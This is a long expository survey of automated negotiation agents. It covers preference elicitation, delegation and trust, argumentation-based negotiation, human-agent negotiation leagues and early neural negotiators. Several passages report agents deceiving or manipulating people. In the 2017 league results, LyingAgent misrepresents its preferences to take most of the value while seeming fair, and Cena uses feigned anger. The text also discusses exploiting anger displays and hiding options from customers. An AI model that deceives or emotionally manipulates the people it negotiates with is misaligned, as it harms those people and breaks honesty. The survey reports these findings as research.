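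AgentKT asks its questions early. As Ninagawa, Mohammad and Greenwald (2021) explain in *Baseline Strategies for the ANAC Automated Negotiation League*, it takes the user's best deal and replaces one value at a time with the value from the worst deal. For the buyer, the resulting deals are high/fast/long, low/slow/long and low/fast/short. The buyer would rank the third deal highest and the first lowest, which shows that price matters most and the warranty least. AgentKT would then set the weights at 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, fairly close to the true 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It asks three more questions about deals it is likely to propose.

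AgentKT earned the highest utility of the finalists, but only 0.016 more than Hamming Agent, which asked the user no questions. AgentKT incurred a penalty of 0.030 for its questions. It asked the same number regardless of how much the ranking already revealed about the user's preferences. Ninagawa and colleagues planned to replace this rule with one that weighs each question's expected value against its penalty.

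They also concluded that the initial rankings probably contained enough information for an agent to do well without asking the user more questions. The results support this only weakly, because the finalists differed in how they bargained as well as in what they asked. Testing the same agent with and without its questions would be more informative.

### Agents with real owners

Kasbah, an early online marketplace from the MIT Media Lab, needed much less information from its users. As Chavez and Maes describe in *Kasbah*, people created agents to buy and sell goods for them, and set parameters to guide and limit what the agents did. *A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace* (Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues, 1997) reports a trial in which about 200 people used a slightly modified version intensively for six hours. The trial showed that ordinary people could use such agents,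 but setting limits for the sale of a single item is much simpler than describing trade-offs among several issues.

Walmart later had a chatbot made by Pactum AI negotiate with people at some of its suppliers. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a pilot with 89 suppliers. The chatbot reached agreements with 64% of them, compared with a target of 20%, and took 11 days on average. Walmart saved an average of 1.5% and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days. DeWitt was a Walmart executive, so these figures come partly from the company. They don't show whether human buyers would have got better terms.

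### What makes delegation difficult?

In *When Will Negotiation Agents Be Able to Represent Us?* (2017), Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues noted that fully autonomous negotiators were still rare outside research. Part of the difficulty is that a utility function leaves out much of what people care about. Whether people accept a deal also depends on whether they lose face, feel that the other side listened, and expect a good relationship afterwards. Their preferences can even reverse when they learn what the other side is getting. The buyer might be happy with a utility of 0.6 from low/slow/short until it learns that the supplier gets 0.8.

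Someone also has to decide which issues and values belong in the domain, and most users lack the expertise to do this. An accurate description of the domain may be too complicated for them to check, while a simple one may lead the agent to misjudge offers. Baarslag and colleagues suggest that the agent use a detailed model for its calculations and a simpler one for its conversations with the user.

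An agent that works for the same person for months also has to ask about their preferences again from time to time, because preferences change. Otherwise it will bargain for what the user used to want. Long-term use also creates opportunities for trades over time. For example, neighbours' agents could trade electricity now for electricity later, although neither household knows exactly what it will need.

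The remaining obstacle is trust. The more an agent can do without supervision, the more harm its mistakes can cause, and people are reluctant to give up control when they don't understand what it is doing. Baarslag and colleagues propose that the agent do most of the searching and bargaining but bring possible deals back to the user for approval or new instructions. How often it should do so is an open question, since constant requests for approval would defeat the purpose of delegating.

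They also want agents to explain the possible consequences of their actions in plain terms. When little is at stake, a guaranteed range of prices may be enough, but larger decisions call for a measure of the risk. The agent's individual moves can stay unpredictable, which makes the agent harder to exploit. But a price guarantee protects the user only on price. An agent told never to pay the high price could still accept a short warranty that the user would have refused.

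The Hybrid Intelligence league planned for ANAC 2027 addresses shared control between a person and an agent. Its joint scores will measure how well the two work together, but not whether the person would trust the agent to negotiate alone.

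## Do arguments help agents reach agreement?

An agent that can send only bids cannot explain why it rejects one. When the supplier in the running example turns down low/slow/long, the buyer does not learn that the supplier is worried about repair costs, and cannot correct the supplier if it has overestimated them. The agents described so far may have to estimate preferences, but they treat those preferences as fixed and look for the best deal in a domain that does not change.

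In argumentation-based negotiation, agents can also send reasons for their offers and refusals. According to *Argumentation-based negotiation* (2003), a review by Iyad Rahwan and colleagues, supporters of this approach consider it essential in some cases where agents do not meet the usual assumptions about rationality. For example, an agent may be wrong about what a deal is worth to it.

### Reasons, promises and threats

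*Agents that Reason and Negotiate by Arguing* (Parsons, Sierra and Jennings, 1998) adds critiques and explanations to the ordinary exchange of proposals. An agent uses a critique to say which parts of a proposal it cannot accept, and an explanation to say why. For example, a supplier could reply that it cannot accept a long warranty (a critique) because repairs cost too much (an explanation).

Van Veenen and Prakken, in *A Protocol for Arguing about Rejections in Negotiation*, see two advantages in giving a reason for a rejection. The buyer can take the reason into account in its next offer, and can dispute it if it is wrong. Suppose the buyer shows that the new parts rarely fail, and the supplier raises its score for a long warranty from 0 to 0.5. The value of low/slow/long to the supplier then rises from 0.3 to 0.55, although the buyer has conceded nothing.

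Researchers had already tried automating persuasion in labour negotiations, with the PERSUADER program that Sycara (1990) describes in *Persuasive Argumentation in Negotiation*. Kraus, Sycara and Evenchik (1998), in *Reaching agreements through argumentation*, later developed a logical model of agents that argue to change each other's intentions. Parsons and colleagues list five types of argument from an early version of that model, which the buyer could use like this:

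| Type of argument | What the buyer might tell the supplier |
|---|---|
| Threat | Without fast delivery, we will cancel our other orders. |
| Promise of a reward | If you deliver fast, we will order more next year. |
| Appeal to precedent | You delivered fast last time. |
| Appeal to prevailing practice | Your competitors all deliver fast. |
| Appeal to self-interest | Fast delivery would save you storage costs. |

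Threats and promises work by changing the consequences of a decision. Suppose the supplier has another customer whose order is worth 0.6 to it, so it refuses low/fast/short, which is worth 0.5. If the buyer promises future business worth 0.2, accepting becomes worth 0.7. If the buyer threatens to cancel business worth 0.2, refusing becomes worth 0.4. In both cases the supplier should accept if it believes the buyer. But the promise leaves it with 0.7, while the threat leaves it with 0.5, less than the 0.6 it would have had without the threat.

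### The picture and the mirror

Parsons and colleagues illustrate their method with two home-improvement agents. One wants to hang a picture and has a hammer, a screw and a screwdriver, but no nail. The other wants to hang a mirror and has a nail, but no hammer. Each agent reasons from a knowledge base, a collection of facts and rules. Each knows how to do its own job with a hammer and a nail, but only the picture agent knows how to hang a mirror with a screw and a screwdriver instead.

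| Exchange | Can the picture go up? | Can the mirror go up? | What the mirror agent thinks at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | no | no |
| The picture agent gets the nail | yes | no | no |
| The mirror agent gets the hammer | no | yes | yes |
| They swap the nail for the screw and screwdriver | yes | yes | no |

The last exchange satisfies both agents, but they probably wouldn't find it by making offers without arguments. The picture agent doesn't know that the other agent has a mirror to hang, and the mirror agent would see no use for a screw.

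An argument here consists of a conclusion and the steps that lead to it. The picture agent asks for the nail and explains that it wants to hang a picture and lacks only a nail. The mirror agent replies that it needs the nail to hang its mirror. The picture agent now knows the other agent's goal, so it answers that a screw and a screwdriver would hang the mirror, and that it can spare both. The mirror agent adds this rule to its knowledge base. Its argument depended on the nail being the only way to hang the mirror, so it drops the argument and agrees to the swap.

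The mirror agent's reply is a rebuttal, which attacks an argument's conclusion. The picture agent's answer is an undercut, which attacks one of the steps in an argument. In Parsons and colleagues' system, an agent accepts a proposal if it can find neither kind of attack. If it finds one, it looks for another way to meet the same goal. If the argument for the proposal contradicts itself, the agents need a completely new proposal.

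Other researchers use a rule from the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung, which ignores the arguments' content and considers only which ones attack which. A set of arguments is a stable extension if no member attacks another member and the set attacks every argument outside it. At first, the request for the nail and the mirror agent's refusal attack each other, so each forms a stable extension by itself and the rule does not settle the dispute. The argument about the screw then attacks the refusal and is not itself attacked. The only stable extension is now the request together with that argument, so the request stands.

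### Asking what the other side needs

The example of the picture and the mirror shows that an argument can uncover a deal, but not how often this happens. *An empirical study of interest-based negotiation* (Pasquier, Hollands and colleagues, 2010) tested this with simulations. In interest-based negotiation, a form of argumentation-based negotiation, agents discuss the goals behind their demands.

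In Pasquier and colleagues' introductory example, a customer wants to rent a car for at most $250 from an agent that will not go below $300, so bargaining over the car is bound to fail. But if the agent asks what the car is for, it learns that the customer has to get to a conference in Sydney and can offer a flight for $250, a move they call reframing. The agent loses nothing by switching if it earns $100 from the ticket and would have earned $100 from renting the car at its opening price of $400.

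In the simulations, each agent could reach its goal through four alternative plans, which required different resources. It knew the value of its own resources but could misjudge the value of the other agent's. The agents first bargained in the ordinary way. If that failed, an agent could ask about the other's goal and suggest a plan that it believed used resources worth less. The other agent accepted the advice without question and changed its estimates until the suggested plan seemed to use resources worth slightly less than its current plan did. The agents then bargained again.

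Pasquier and colleagues varied each agent's error from 70% too low to 70% too high in steps of 5%, giving 29 × 29 = 841 combinations. For each combination, they generated 100 random scenarios and ran each one with and without reframing, or 168,200 negotiations in total. They did this for a buyer and a seller, for two agents with goals when only one agent could give advice, and for two agents that could both give advice.

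| Setting | Errors | Extra goals reached per 100 negotiations |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer and seller | all | 2.2 for the buyer |
| Buyer and seller | buyer's estimates too low | 4.3 for the buyer |
| One agent gives advice | all | 4.2 for the agent receiving it, 0.2 for the adviser |
| One agent gives advice | adviser's estimates too high, the other's too low | −1.8 for the adviser |
| Both give advice | all | 8.1 for the two together |
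| Both give advice | both agents' estimates too high | 0 |

Reframing made no difference when each agent overestimated the other's resources, because they made generous offers and reached a deal immediately. It helped when an agent's estimates were too low. A buyer would not pay more than it thought a resource was worth, so if its estimate was below the seller's minimum, no bargaining strategy could produce a deal. Reframing could correct the estimate or direct the buyer to something else.

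The paper also reports a gain of 13.4 when the buyer and seller both underestimated. This is hard to reconcile with the average of 4.3 for all cases where the buyer underestimated. The two figures together would mean that reframing did harm when only the buyer underestimated, but Pasquier and colleagues found no such harm between buyers and sellers.

They also report cheaper plans and more profitable deals. These gains are less certain than the extra goals, because the model measures them by each agent's valuations, which the advice changes.

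### When arguing costs more than it gains

Arguing takes more messages, and it sometimes prevented a deal. In Pasquier and colleagues' model, an agent drops its current plan when bargaining fails and tries the next one. An agent that receives advice reconsiders all its plans, but its adviser does not. The adviser can therefore run out of plans while the other agent still has several to try, which is why advisers sometimes did worse.

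Even when both agents can give advice, reframing can prevent a deal by changing the order in which they try their plans. Suppose only each agent's third plan would lead to a deal. Without reframing, the agents reach those plans at the same time and agree. If advice moves one agent's third plan to the front, that agent may try and discard it before the other is ready. Pasquier and colleagues describe such cases as rare. They also found that repeated advice could put an agent in a loop, so they programmed the agents to detect this and return to ordinary bargaining.

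An agent may also lose by revealing its goal too soon. Suppose cars are cheaper than flights, but flights are more profitable for the travel agent. If the customer says at the start that she wants to get to Sydney, the travel agent might pretend to have no cars, or raise the price of cars to make the flight look attractive. Pasquier and colleagues therefore let their agents reveal goals only after bargaining had failed, although they thought earlier reframing might produce better results overall.

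Karunatillake, Jennings and colleagues (2009), in *Dialogue games that agents play within a society*, found that arguing early was more efficient than arguing late. They simulated a society of agents that had to allocate tasks among themselves and whose roles gave them obligations to one another. In one example, a student, Andy, has to hand in his thesis, but a project manager, Cindy, wants him to work on software. Andy may refuse because he doesn't know that Cindy has become his manager, or that the university will pay a large penalty if the software is late. If she tells him, he has a reason to change his mind.

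Agents in the simulations could question why another agent had failed to meet an obligation, demand compensation, or trade obligations. When agents had incomplete knowledge of their society, those that argued did better than those that did not. The advantage shrank as the number of obligations grew, probably because an agent with many obligations to call on can more easily find someone else to do a task.

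Karunatillake and colleagues measured how well the society did as a whole, while the travel agent example concerns what one customer might lose. Early disclosure could therefore help the group and still be a mistake for the agent that discloses first.

### Choosing arguments for an unknown opponent

An argument works only if it fits what the other side believes, which an agent usually doesn't know. *Arguing and negotiating using incomplete negotiators profiles* (Dimopoulos, Mailly and Moraitis, 2021) describes an agent that prepares for several possible opponents at once. It chooses the offer it ranks highest for its own reasons, then looks for reasons that would persuade the opponent.

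Suppose a seller wants to sell a car made outside Europe. It knows that the customer prefers European cars and cares about safety, but not whether the customer can pay the full price at once. The seller can point out that the car has five airbags, which answers the first objection, and can offer payment by instalments, which answers a possible second one. If these are the only objections, the customer would respond as follows:

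| Seller's arguments | If the customer can pay at once | If the customer cannot |
|---|---|---|
| None | refuses | refuses |
| Airbags | accepts | refuses |
| Instalments | refuses | refuses |
| Both | accepts | accepts |

The seller should use both arguments, because together they work against either customer. In general, the agent looks for a set of arguments that makes its offer acceptable under every possible opponent profile, or as many as it can. Each argument that the opponent may or may not have can double the number of profiles, so ten such arguments can produce 1,024. The agent may also be unsure which arguments the opponent considers stronger, which adds more profiles.

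Most of the opponent models described earlier need several bids to become useful, but this agent can plan for its uncertainty from the start. It also learns from objections. If the customer complains about the price, the seller can discard the profiles in which price was not a problem. Dimopoulos and colleagues report that these methods increased the number of agreements in their experiments, but more agreements do not necessarily mean good deals for the side that gave in.

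An agent can also use a model of its opponent's arguments to decide when to stop arguing. In an example from *Stability in Abstract Argumentation* (2020), an agent can work out that the argument for an offer will fail whichever expected reply the opponent gives. The agent can then move on to another offer, which saves rounds and may lead to a better result.

### Why arguing agents remained rare

Pasquier and colleagues cite a 2006 survey of 74 articles on automated negotiation, only seven of which used argumentation. One reason is that argumentation requires a lot of preparation. An agent can read a bid as a list of values, but according to *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (2020), agents that argue often also need a shared language for what they argue about and a way to revise their beliefs. Pasquier and colleagues gave both agents a complete and correct list of the goals,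 the resources and the ways to achieve each goal. For a real market, someone would have to write that list and keep it up to date.

Building arguments can also take a lot of computation. Parsons and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete in ordinary propositional logic, so no known method is fast in every case. They solve this by limiting agents to simple if-then rules, so that the time needed grows only in proportion to the number of statements in the language. Such rules are nearly enough for the picture and mirror example, but they restrict what agents can argue about.

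Most argumentation methods also assume that two agents negotiate without interruption. *Numerical Abstract Persuasion Argumentation for Expressing Concurrent Multi-Agent Negotiations* (2020) points out that an agent in several negotiations at once may give away a resource in one while still arguing about it in another, and proposes a framework to handle this. A factory in ANAC's supply chain league would face the same problem.

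A more basic objection is that arguments may be false. The mirror agent believes whatever it hears, so it would give up its nail for nothing if the screw turned out to be too weak to hold the mirror. The agents in Pasquier and colleagues' simulations are just as trusting. An agent could hide its goal, invent one, or recommend a bad plan. Pasquier and colleagues reply that they found no case in which an agent could easily calculate that lying would benefit it. They add that the complexity that kept them from proving honesty is the best policy would also make lies hard to plan. This is weak protection, because a lie can help an agent without being the best possible lie.

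ANAC has done little to test these ideas. None of the challenges in its main league from 2010 to 2026 centred on arguments, and the alternating offers protocol has no message for sending them. Arguments would also be of little use in the standard domains. Each side's utility function is normally fixed and correct, so an agent cannot discover that it has misjudged a deal. It could still explain its preferences to its opponent, but Baarslag's tests of opponent models suggest that both sides would gain little from this. Arguing is more useful when agents misjudge what things are worth or don't know all their options, as in Pasquier and colleagues' simulations.

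Language models may reduce the need for agents to share a formal language, because they can interpret ordinary remarks, as in the 2026 work on preference estimation. But Parsons and colleagues wanted arguments to do more than improve an agent's estimate of its opponent's preferences, since the mirror agent also revised its beliefs about what it needed.

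## What happens when the opponent is a person?

Designers tuned most of the agents described so far against other programs, which reply almost instantly and never take offence. The tuned version of Renting and colleagues' Dynamic Agent, for example, hardly concedes until the last second. A person can't respond in that second and may have given up long before.

People also make few offers, so frequency models have little to count and MiCRO hardly concedes.

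### Fairness and frustration

In *Can Automated Agents Proficiently Negotiate With Humans?*, Lin and Kraus (2010) review agents that researchers had tested with people. They point out that people often don't maximise their expected utility, and that fairness and reciprocity influence what they accept. The standard illustration is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and neither player gets anything if the other refuses. A program that maximises only its own payoff accepts any positive amount, but people often reject a small share.

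The same thing can happen in the buyer and supplier example. If the supplier insists on middle/slow/short, the buyer gets 0.3 and the supplier 0.9. Most of the agents in earlier sections would eventually accept if they would otherwise get zero. A human buyer who could see or guess the supplier's share might walk away, as people later did from some neural negotiators.

Mell notes in *Human-Like Agents for Repeated Negotiation* that people behave similarly, but not identically, with agents and with other people. Lin and Kraus cite an experiment by Sanfey in which people rejected unfair offers significantly more often when they came from humans than from a computer. An agent may therefore be able to drive a harder bargain than a person could, at least if the other side knows it is a program.

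Equilibrium strategies did badly with people even when both sides had full information and the equilibrium was easy to compute. An equilibrium agent kept proposing the same offer, which frustrated the people it faced, and the talks often ended without a deal. None of the agents that Lin and Kraus review used an equilibrium strategy.

### Early agents that bargained with people

An agent can learn from data how people behave. Katz and Kraus built one for the ultimatum game that met a new person each time. Suppose it has $100 to divide and the first person accepts $40. The agent assumes that $45 would also have succeeded, and offers the next person a little less. If that person rejects $35, the agent assumes that $30 would have failed too, and raises its next offer. It therefore learns from each answer about many offers it never made. The agent earned more on average than people did in the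 same role, but it dealt with a single issue and never bargained with the same person over several rounds.

Gal and colleagues used a game called Colored Trails, in which players trade coloured chips that they need to cross a board. Their agent learned to predict whether a person would accept a trade and used these predictions to choose its proposals. It did better than human players and better than agents that followed the Nash equilibrium or proposed the Nash bargaining solution.

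An agent's results against other programs did not reliably predict its results against people. Jonker and colleagues built an agent for negotiations between a buyer and a seller over several issues. Agents buying from agents usually did better than people buying from people. But people buying from the agent did somewhat better than agents buying from agents. They thought this was because the people made the agent concede more than they conceded themselves.

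AutONA, which bargained over the price and quantity of a product, also did worse than people at first. After the first trials, its designers adjusted its settings, and it then performed about as well as people. They expected it to need new settings in other environments.

Because of such results, Lin and Kraus argue that designers must test these agents with people, not only against other programs. Trials with people are slow, though, and Lin et al. (2010) found that using agents written by other people, which they call peer-designed agents, could make evaluation easier. The two positions are compatible if designers use peer-designed agents to find weak strategies early and run the final test with people.

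### QOAgent, KBAgent and NegoChat

QOAgent was more general. It could bargain over many issues in different domains, and it met each person only once. Each side could send several messages per round, ask questions and make promises that the rules did not enforce. The value of a deal could rise or fall over time. Either side could walk out, and if the deadline passed without a deal, both received a fixed status quo outcome.

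QOAgent starts with a short list of opponent types, each with its own additive utility function. One type might care mostly about the long term and another about immediate gains. After each offer or reply, the agent uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each type. This resembles Hindriks and Tykhonov's method, but the designer supplies a few complete profiles, so the agent doesn't have to build thousands of combinations.

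QOAgent chooses its offers with a maximin rule, which compares options by their worst result, instead of calculating expected utility, as is usual. It also has a random element, which Lin and Kraus think makes an agent harder to manipulate and more flexible about what it accepts.

In several domains, QOAgent reached more agreements than people did and scored higher than its human counterparts. The two sides' combined utility was also higher than when two people negotiated, so QOAgent's gains did not come simply from taking a larger share of the same total.

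QOAgent could not represent a person whose preferences matched none of the types on its list, and it slowed down or performed worse when it had to handle many offers. Both weaknesses matter outside the laboratory. An agent in an open market would also meet other programs, and QOAgent's designers had not shown that it could do well against them.

Oshrat, Lin and Kraus followed it in 2009 with KBAgent, which also negotiated with each person only once but used records of other people's negotiations to estimate which offers a new person was likely to accept. This suits human opponents because an agent can't learn much from the few offers one person makes.

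People had to negotiate with these agents in a structured language. NegoChat, which Rosenfeld and colleagues presented in 2014, let people type freely. Its designers found that adding a language module to an existing agent was not enough, because people tend to settle one issue at a time. NegoChat therefore bargained issue by issue, and could reopen an earlier issue if the remaining ones could not be settled.

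### What IAGO adds

Genius and similar platforms expect a complete bid at every turn. *IAGO* (Mell and Gratch, 2016) describes a platform for negotiations between agents and people that allows more natural behaviour. Mell and Gratch built it after studying recorded negotiations, in which people rarely made complete offers until late.

In IAGO (Interactive Arbitration Guide Online), a person bargains in a web browser with an animated character. Either side can act at any time, in four ways:

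| Action | What the buyer in the example could do |
|---|---|
| Partial offer | Propose the low price and leave delivery and warranty open |
| Statement of preference | Say that price matters more than delivery |
| Emotional display | Show anger at a demand for the high price |
| Message | Appeal to the supplier's sense of fairness |

Partial offers are usually not binding, so an agent can't treat a person's agreement on price as final. The agent can learn from preference statements what it would otherwise have to infer from bids, although people can lie about what they want. IAGO also alerts the agent when the person has been silent for a while, so that the agent can repeat a message or soften its last offer.

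IAGO lets a researcher set the issues, both sides' utility functions, the messages a person can choose from, the emotions each side can show and the character's appearance. It also records every action and when it happens. To test the effect of anger, for instance, a researcher could have two groups negotiate with the same agent making the same offers, and change only the agent's expression.

Mell and Gratch argue in *Grumpy & Pinocchio* that platforms built for negotiation between two programs often omit the irrational behaviour, natural language and deception found in human negotiation. The IAGO platform accommodates all three, but in a limited form, because a researcher can restrict the person to a fixed list of sentences. The agent then doesn't have to interpret free text, and a misunderstood sentence is less likely to prevent a deal.

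### The first human-agent league

ANAC used IAGO for its first league against people, in 2017. *Results of the First Annual Human-Agent League* (Mell, Gratch and colleagues, 2018) covers five entrants and Pinocchio, a simple agent that came with the platform. Each agent faced a different group of 25 people from the United States, recruited through the online work platform Mechanical Turk. The researchers excluded a total of ten people whose agents had crashed.

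The two sides had ten minutes to divide 14 items of four kinds, in groups of 3, 2, 6 and 3. Both valued the group of six most, but they valued the two groups of three differently, so both could gain by trading those items. There were 4 × 3 × 7 × 4 = 336 ways to divide everything. If the talks failed, each side received a minimum number of points. People earned lottery tickets for a cash prize according to their points, which gave them a reason to bargain seriously.

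After negotiating with an agent, the human participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how satisfied they were with the deal, how much they liked the agent and whether they would negotiate with it again. Mell and colleagues combined the ratings into a likeability score and gave separate prizes for points and likeability.

| Agent | How it bargained | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LyingAgent | Friendly, but misled people about its preferences | Most points, 9.64 more than Pinocchio |
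| Agent Cena | Demanded 90% of the value, used tough language and showed negative emotions | Second for points, 6.86 more than Pinocchio |
| Agent Wotan | Opened high but conceded further and faster than Cena, with neutral language | Most liked entrant, 1.18 below Pinocchio |
| Elphaba | Showed anger, happiness or sadness, depending on how reliable the person seemed | Second for likeability, 1.47 below Pinocchio |
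| Agent Murphy | Assumed the worst about the person's preferences and told jokes | No prize |
| Pinocchio | Asked about preferences, made fair partial offers and showed only positive emotions | Most liked overall |

The entrants' agents were more elaborate than Pinocchio, but people liked none of them as much. The difference between Wotan and Pinocchio was just short of statistical significance. The differences between Wotan and Elphaba and between the two top scorers were also not significant, so the order within each category is uncertain.

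One of the three likeability questions asked about satisfaction with the agreement, so the score partly measured the deal itself. People liked Cena and Wotan less when the agents took a larger share of the points. LyingAgent often took close to 70% of the points, but its ratings did not fall as its share rose, because people thought they were getting a fair deal. It claimed to have the same preferences as the person, so giving up items that were worth little to it looked like a sacrifice.

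### Why more talk did not always help

People liked the agent Wotan more when it sent more messages. They liked another agent, Cena, less when it sent more, probably because its messages were mostly aggressive.

LyingAgent and Elphaba tended to score lower when they made many offers, while Cena tended to score higher. These correlations do not prove that the number of offers affected the score. As Mell and colleagues point out, an agent that answers each refusal with a new offer will make more offers to a disagreeable person, who would probably have given it a worse result anyway.

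Since the participants made few offers, the agents depended on what people told them about their preferences. People seldom lied about their preferences, but most agents made little use of the information. The number of truthful statements had no significant relationship with the scores of four of the five entrants, and the fifth, Elphaba, did worse when it received more of them. LyingAgent had to know what the person wanted before it could pretend to want the same, and it did much better when the person had revealed their preferences, but only if it also made many offers.

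Johnson and Gratch (2020) found a similar gap between understanding and results when they studied implicit information, which a negotiator's behaviour suggests but the negotiator does not state. An agent that paid attention to people's implicit information understood their perspective better but did not get better outcomes, so an agent that understands a person's preferences still needs a strategy that uses this knowledge. An agent that conveyed implicit information seemed to confuse people about its perspective, yet it helped them reach better outcomes.

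### Virtual humans

Much of the work on human-agent negotiation at the University of Southern California (USC) began as an effort to train people. Researchers there built virtual humans, animated characters that can hold a conversation, so that trainees could practice negotiation, leadership, interviewing and dealing with other cultures. In one scenario, the trainee has to persuade a virtual doctor to move his clinic out of a war zone, and a village elder also takes part.

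Besides a bidding strategy, the character needs to recognise speech, interpret sentences, track emotions and reason about what the trainee believes. According to Lin and Kraus, it chooses its negotiation strategy based on how much control it has over the talks, how good the likely outcome is compared with the best available one, how much it trusts the trainee and how committed each party is to the issues. If the current outcome looks harmful, it may become aggressive. Otherwise, it may look for the best issue to discuss next.

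The researchers tested these systems with cadets and civilians, and reported that people enjoyed them and could learn from their mistakes. The researchers did not measure how well the characters negotiated, and at the time of Lin and Kraus's review the characters could not consider arbitrary offers. A character used for training has to respond sensibly to whatever the trainee tries, even if it doesn't have to win.

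In *Negotiation as a Challenge Problem for Virtual Humans*, Gratch, DeVault and colleagues later described a conversational character that lets people practise a wide range of negotiation skills. It uses multi-issue bargaining, much like the buyer and supplier example, because social scientists and computer scientists already use this task for teaching and research. A virtual human is also useful in experiments because it behaves consistently with every participant and doesn't get tired.

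### Do anger and happiness work?

People can often gain concessions from each other by showing anger when they bargain. In an experiment published in 2011, de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch tested whether a program could do the same. People bargained over several issues with an agent that expressed anger, happiness or no emotion. Some saw the emotion on the agent's face, and others read it in text.

Although the participants knew they were facing a computer, they conceded more to an angry agent than to a happy one, much as people do with each other. It made no difference whether the agent expressed the emotion through a facial expression or text. This is better evidence of emotion's effect than Cena's score in the 2017 league, because Cena combined anger with very high demands, and either could have produced its extra points.

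A person may take anger as a sign that the other side has reached its limit. In the example, a supplier that shows anger at a request for the low price might lead the buyer to expect the talks to break down and offer the middle price. A supplier that shows happiness suggests it could accept less. An agent can exploit this even though its real limits haven't changed.

Neither the 2011 experiment nor the 2017 league shows that anger keeps working when the same two sides meet again. Each person in the league negotiated only once, so no one faced Cena or LyingAgent a second time. Mell and colleagues expected both strategies to do worse in repeated negotiations, where people might retaliate or refuse to deal with an agent they disliked.

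The 2018 league introduced repeated negotiations with the same agent. Mell and colleagues reported in *The Likeability-Success Tradeoff* (2019) that the best agent traded favours across negotiations, giving way in one and expecting a return in another. An agent could win and still be popular. The result supports cooperation over time, but it doesn't show what effect anger would have, because the entrants differed in many other ways.

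In HUMAINE, another ANAC competition, agents also negotiated over several rounds, with various people and with other agents. The agent that earned the most utility overall won.

### The 2025 pilot

ANAC ran its human-agent league on IAGO until 2022. It returned to human opponents with a pilot at the IJCAI conference in Montreal in August 2025, in which Aydoğan and colleagues count 1,456 negotiations. Conference participants bargained with agents for prize money in three scenarios, with up to five minutes or 100 offers per negotiation. The agent always made the first offer. ANAC's *HAN 2025 Pilot* (2025) lists 27 players and four fewer negotiations, with these results:

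| Scenario | Negotiations | Ending in a deal | Players' average score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading goods | 446 | 49% | 36.5 |
| Dividing survival tools on an island | 477 | 47% | 30.9 |
| Dividing groceries | 529 | 40% | 29.8 |

More than half of the negotiations failed, but this is not strong evidence that the agents could not deal with people, because the scoring rules encouraged people to take risks. For anyone who played a scenario more than four times, only the best three scores counted. A player who scored 95 in three negotiations and 0 in seven others would average 28.5 but receive a final score of 95 for that scenario. This gave people who played a scenario many times a reason to hold out for excellent deals, even if most of their negotiations failed.

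The most active players could benefit most from this rule. The top two, Hossein Savari and Shota Takayama, played 177 and 203 times and finished with scores above 95. The top four players on the leaderboard accounted for nearly half of all negotiations. Savari and Takayama were also experts who had designed two of that year's winning agents, SAC Agent and Rchan.

Aydoğan and colleagues conclude from the pilot that agents need strategies that are easier to explain and better suited to people. They may be right, but the pilot did not compare agents that explained themselves with agents that didn't. Its leaderboard ranked the people, so it gives little evidence of which negotiating strategies worked best against them.

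### The first full league, in 2026

The 2026 Human-Agent Negotiation league ranked agents that negotiated with people. It kept the alternating-offers format but let both sides add free text, so an agent could explain an offer or try to persuade the person to accept it. According to ANAC's *Call for Submissions* (2026), entrants could write their own program, combine ready-made bidding, acceptance and opponent-modelling parts, or change the prompts of a language model that negotiated.

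The agents first bargained with language models that imitated people of different personalities. The organisers then tested a selection of the agents with people recruited online (Baarslag, 2026, *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition at IJCAI 2026*). Like the peer-designed agents in 2010, the language models are used to remove weak entries before the expensive trials begin. This screening can also remove an agent that does badly against the imitations but that people would have responded to well.

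The practice tournaments during the season show how unreliable small tests can be. In the rounds listed in ANAC's *Tournament 19180 Results*, each agent took part in only 24 negotiations, scored from 0 to 10,000. The agent hagent came first of 23 in one round and 13th of 24 in another, while NeoNegotiator came 21st and 2nd in the same rounds, though neither had changed its version. With scores this variable, an average over 24 negotiations has a standard error of about 850 points. Only 934 points separated first place from tenth on the last leaderboard before the organisers froze it, so the leaderboard was a poor predictor of the final.

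According to ANAC's *Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026), the organisers announced winners for individual advantage and for subjective evaluation. Individual advantage is the utility an agent earns against people, while subjective evaluation uses questionnaires about how people perceived the agent. Separate prizes make sense because in 2017 no entrant placed in the top two for both points and likeability.

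The 2026 interface may have made people easier for programs to deal with. It shows people how their utility has changed over the negotiation, how the offers are distributed and which outcomes are available, which ANAC says is meant to encourage rational behaviour. A person buying from a real supplier has no such display. The organisers also kept a version of the pilot's rule, scoring people on their best sessions so that they could practise without penalty. Unless the rule also limits how often people can try, they can again gain by rejecting reasonable deals and waiting for an outstanding one.

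## How did neural networks learn to negotiate in English?

NegoChat and similar systems could read typed English, but they first translated each sentence into a formal representation and then chose a reply. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook and Georgia Tech trained neural networks to do the whole task from examples. They collected thousands of conversations in which people bargained over books, hats and balls. From these, the networks learned to read messages, write replies and record the final deal. Nobody had to label what each message meant, and the networks learned English only from these conversations.

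### Books, hats and balls

In each negotiation, two sides divide five to seven items between them. Each side sees how many books, hats and balls there are and what each kind is worth to itself, but not to the other side. The whole collection is worth 10 points to each side. Every kind of item has value to at least one side, and at least one kind has value to both, so they cannot both get all 10 points.

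One of Lewis and colleagues' examples has one book, one hat and three balls:

| | Book | Hat | Each ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the network | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Value to the person | 3 | 1 | 2 |

If the network takes the book and the hat and the person takes the balls, the network gets 10 points and the person gets 6. The person instead asked for the book and offered the network everything else, which would have given the network only 3 points and the person only 4.

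When one side declares that they have a deal, each side separately enters the division it thinks they agreed on. If the entries differ, both get zero. They may also give up after ten turns, in which case both also get zero.

Workers on Mechanical Turk produced 5,808 dialogues, averaging 6.6 turns of about eight words each. They reached agreement in 80.1% of the dialogues and averaged 6.0 points, and 76.9% of their deals were Pareto-optimal. Lewis and colleagues set aside 252 of the 2,236 scenarios for testing, so that the networks would face combinations of items and values they had not seen.

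### Learning by imitation

The basic network is recurrent, which means that it processes a conversation one word at a time and keeps a running summary. It starts with six numbers, the quantity and value of each kind of item, and learns to predict the next word. Another part of it processes the complete conversation and predicts the division. Training minimises

loss = −(the sum of log p over all the words) − α · (the sum of log p over all the parts of the division)

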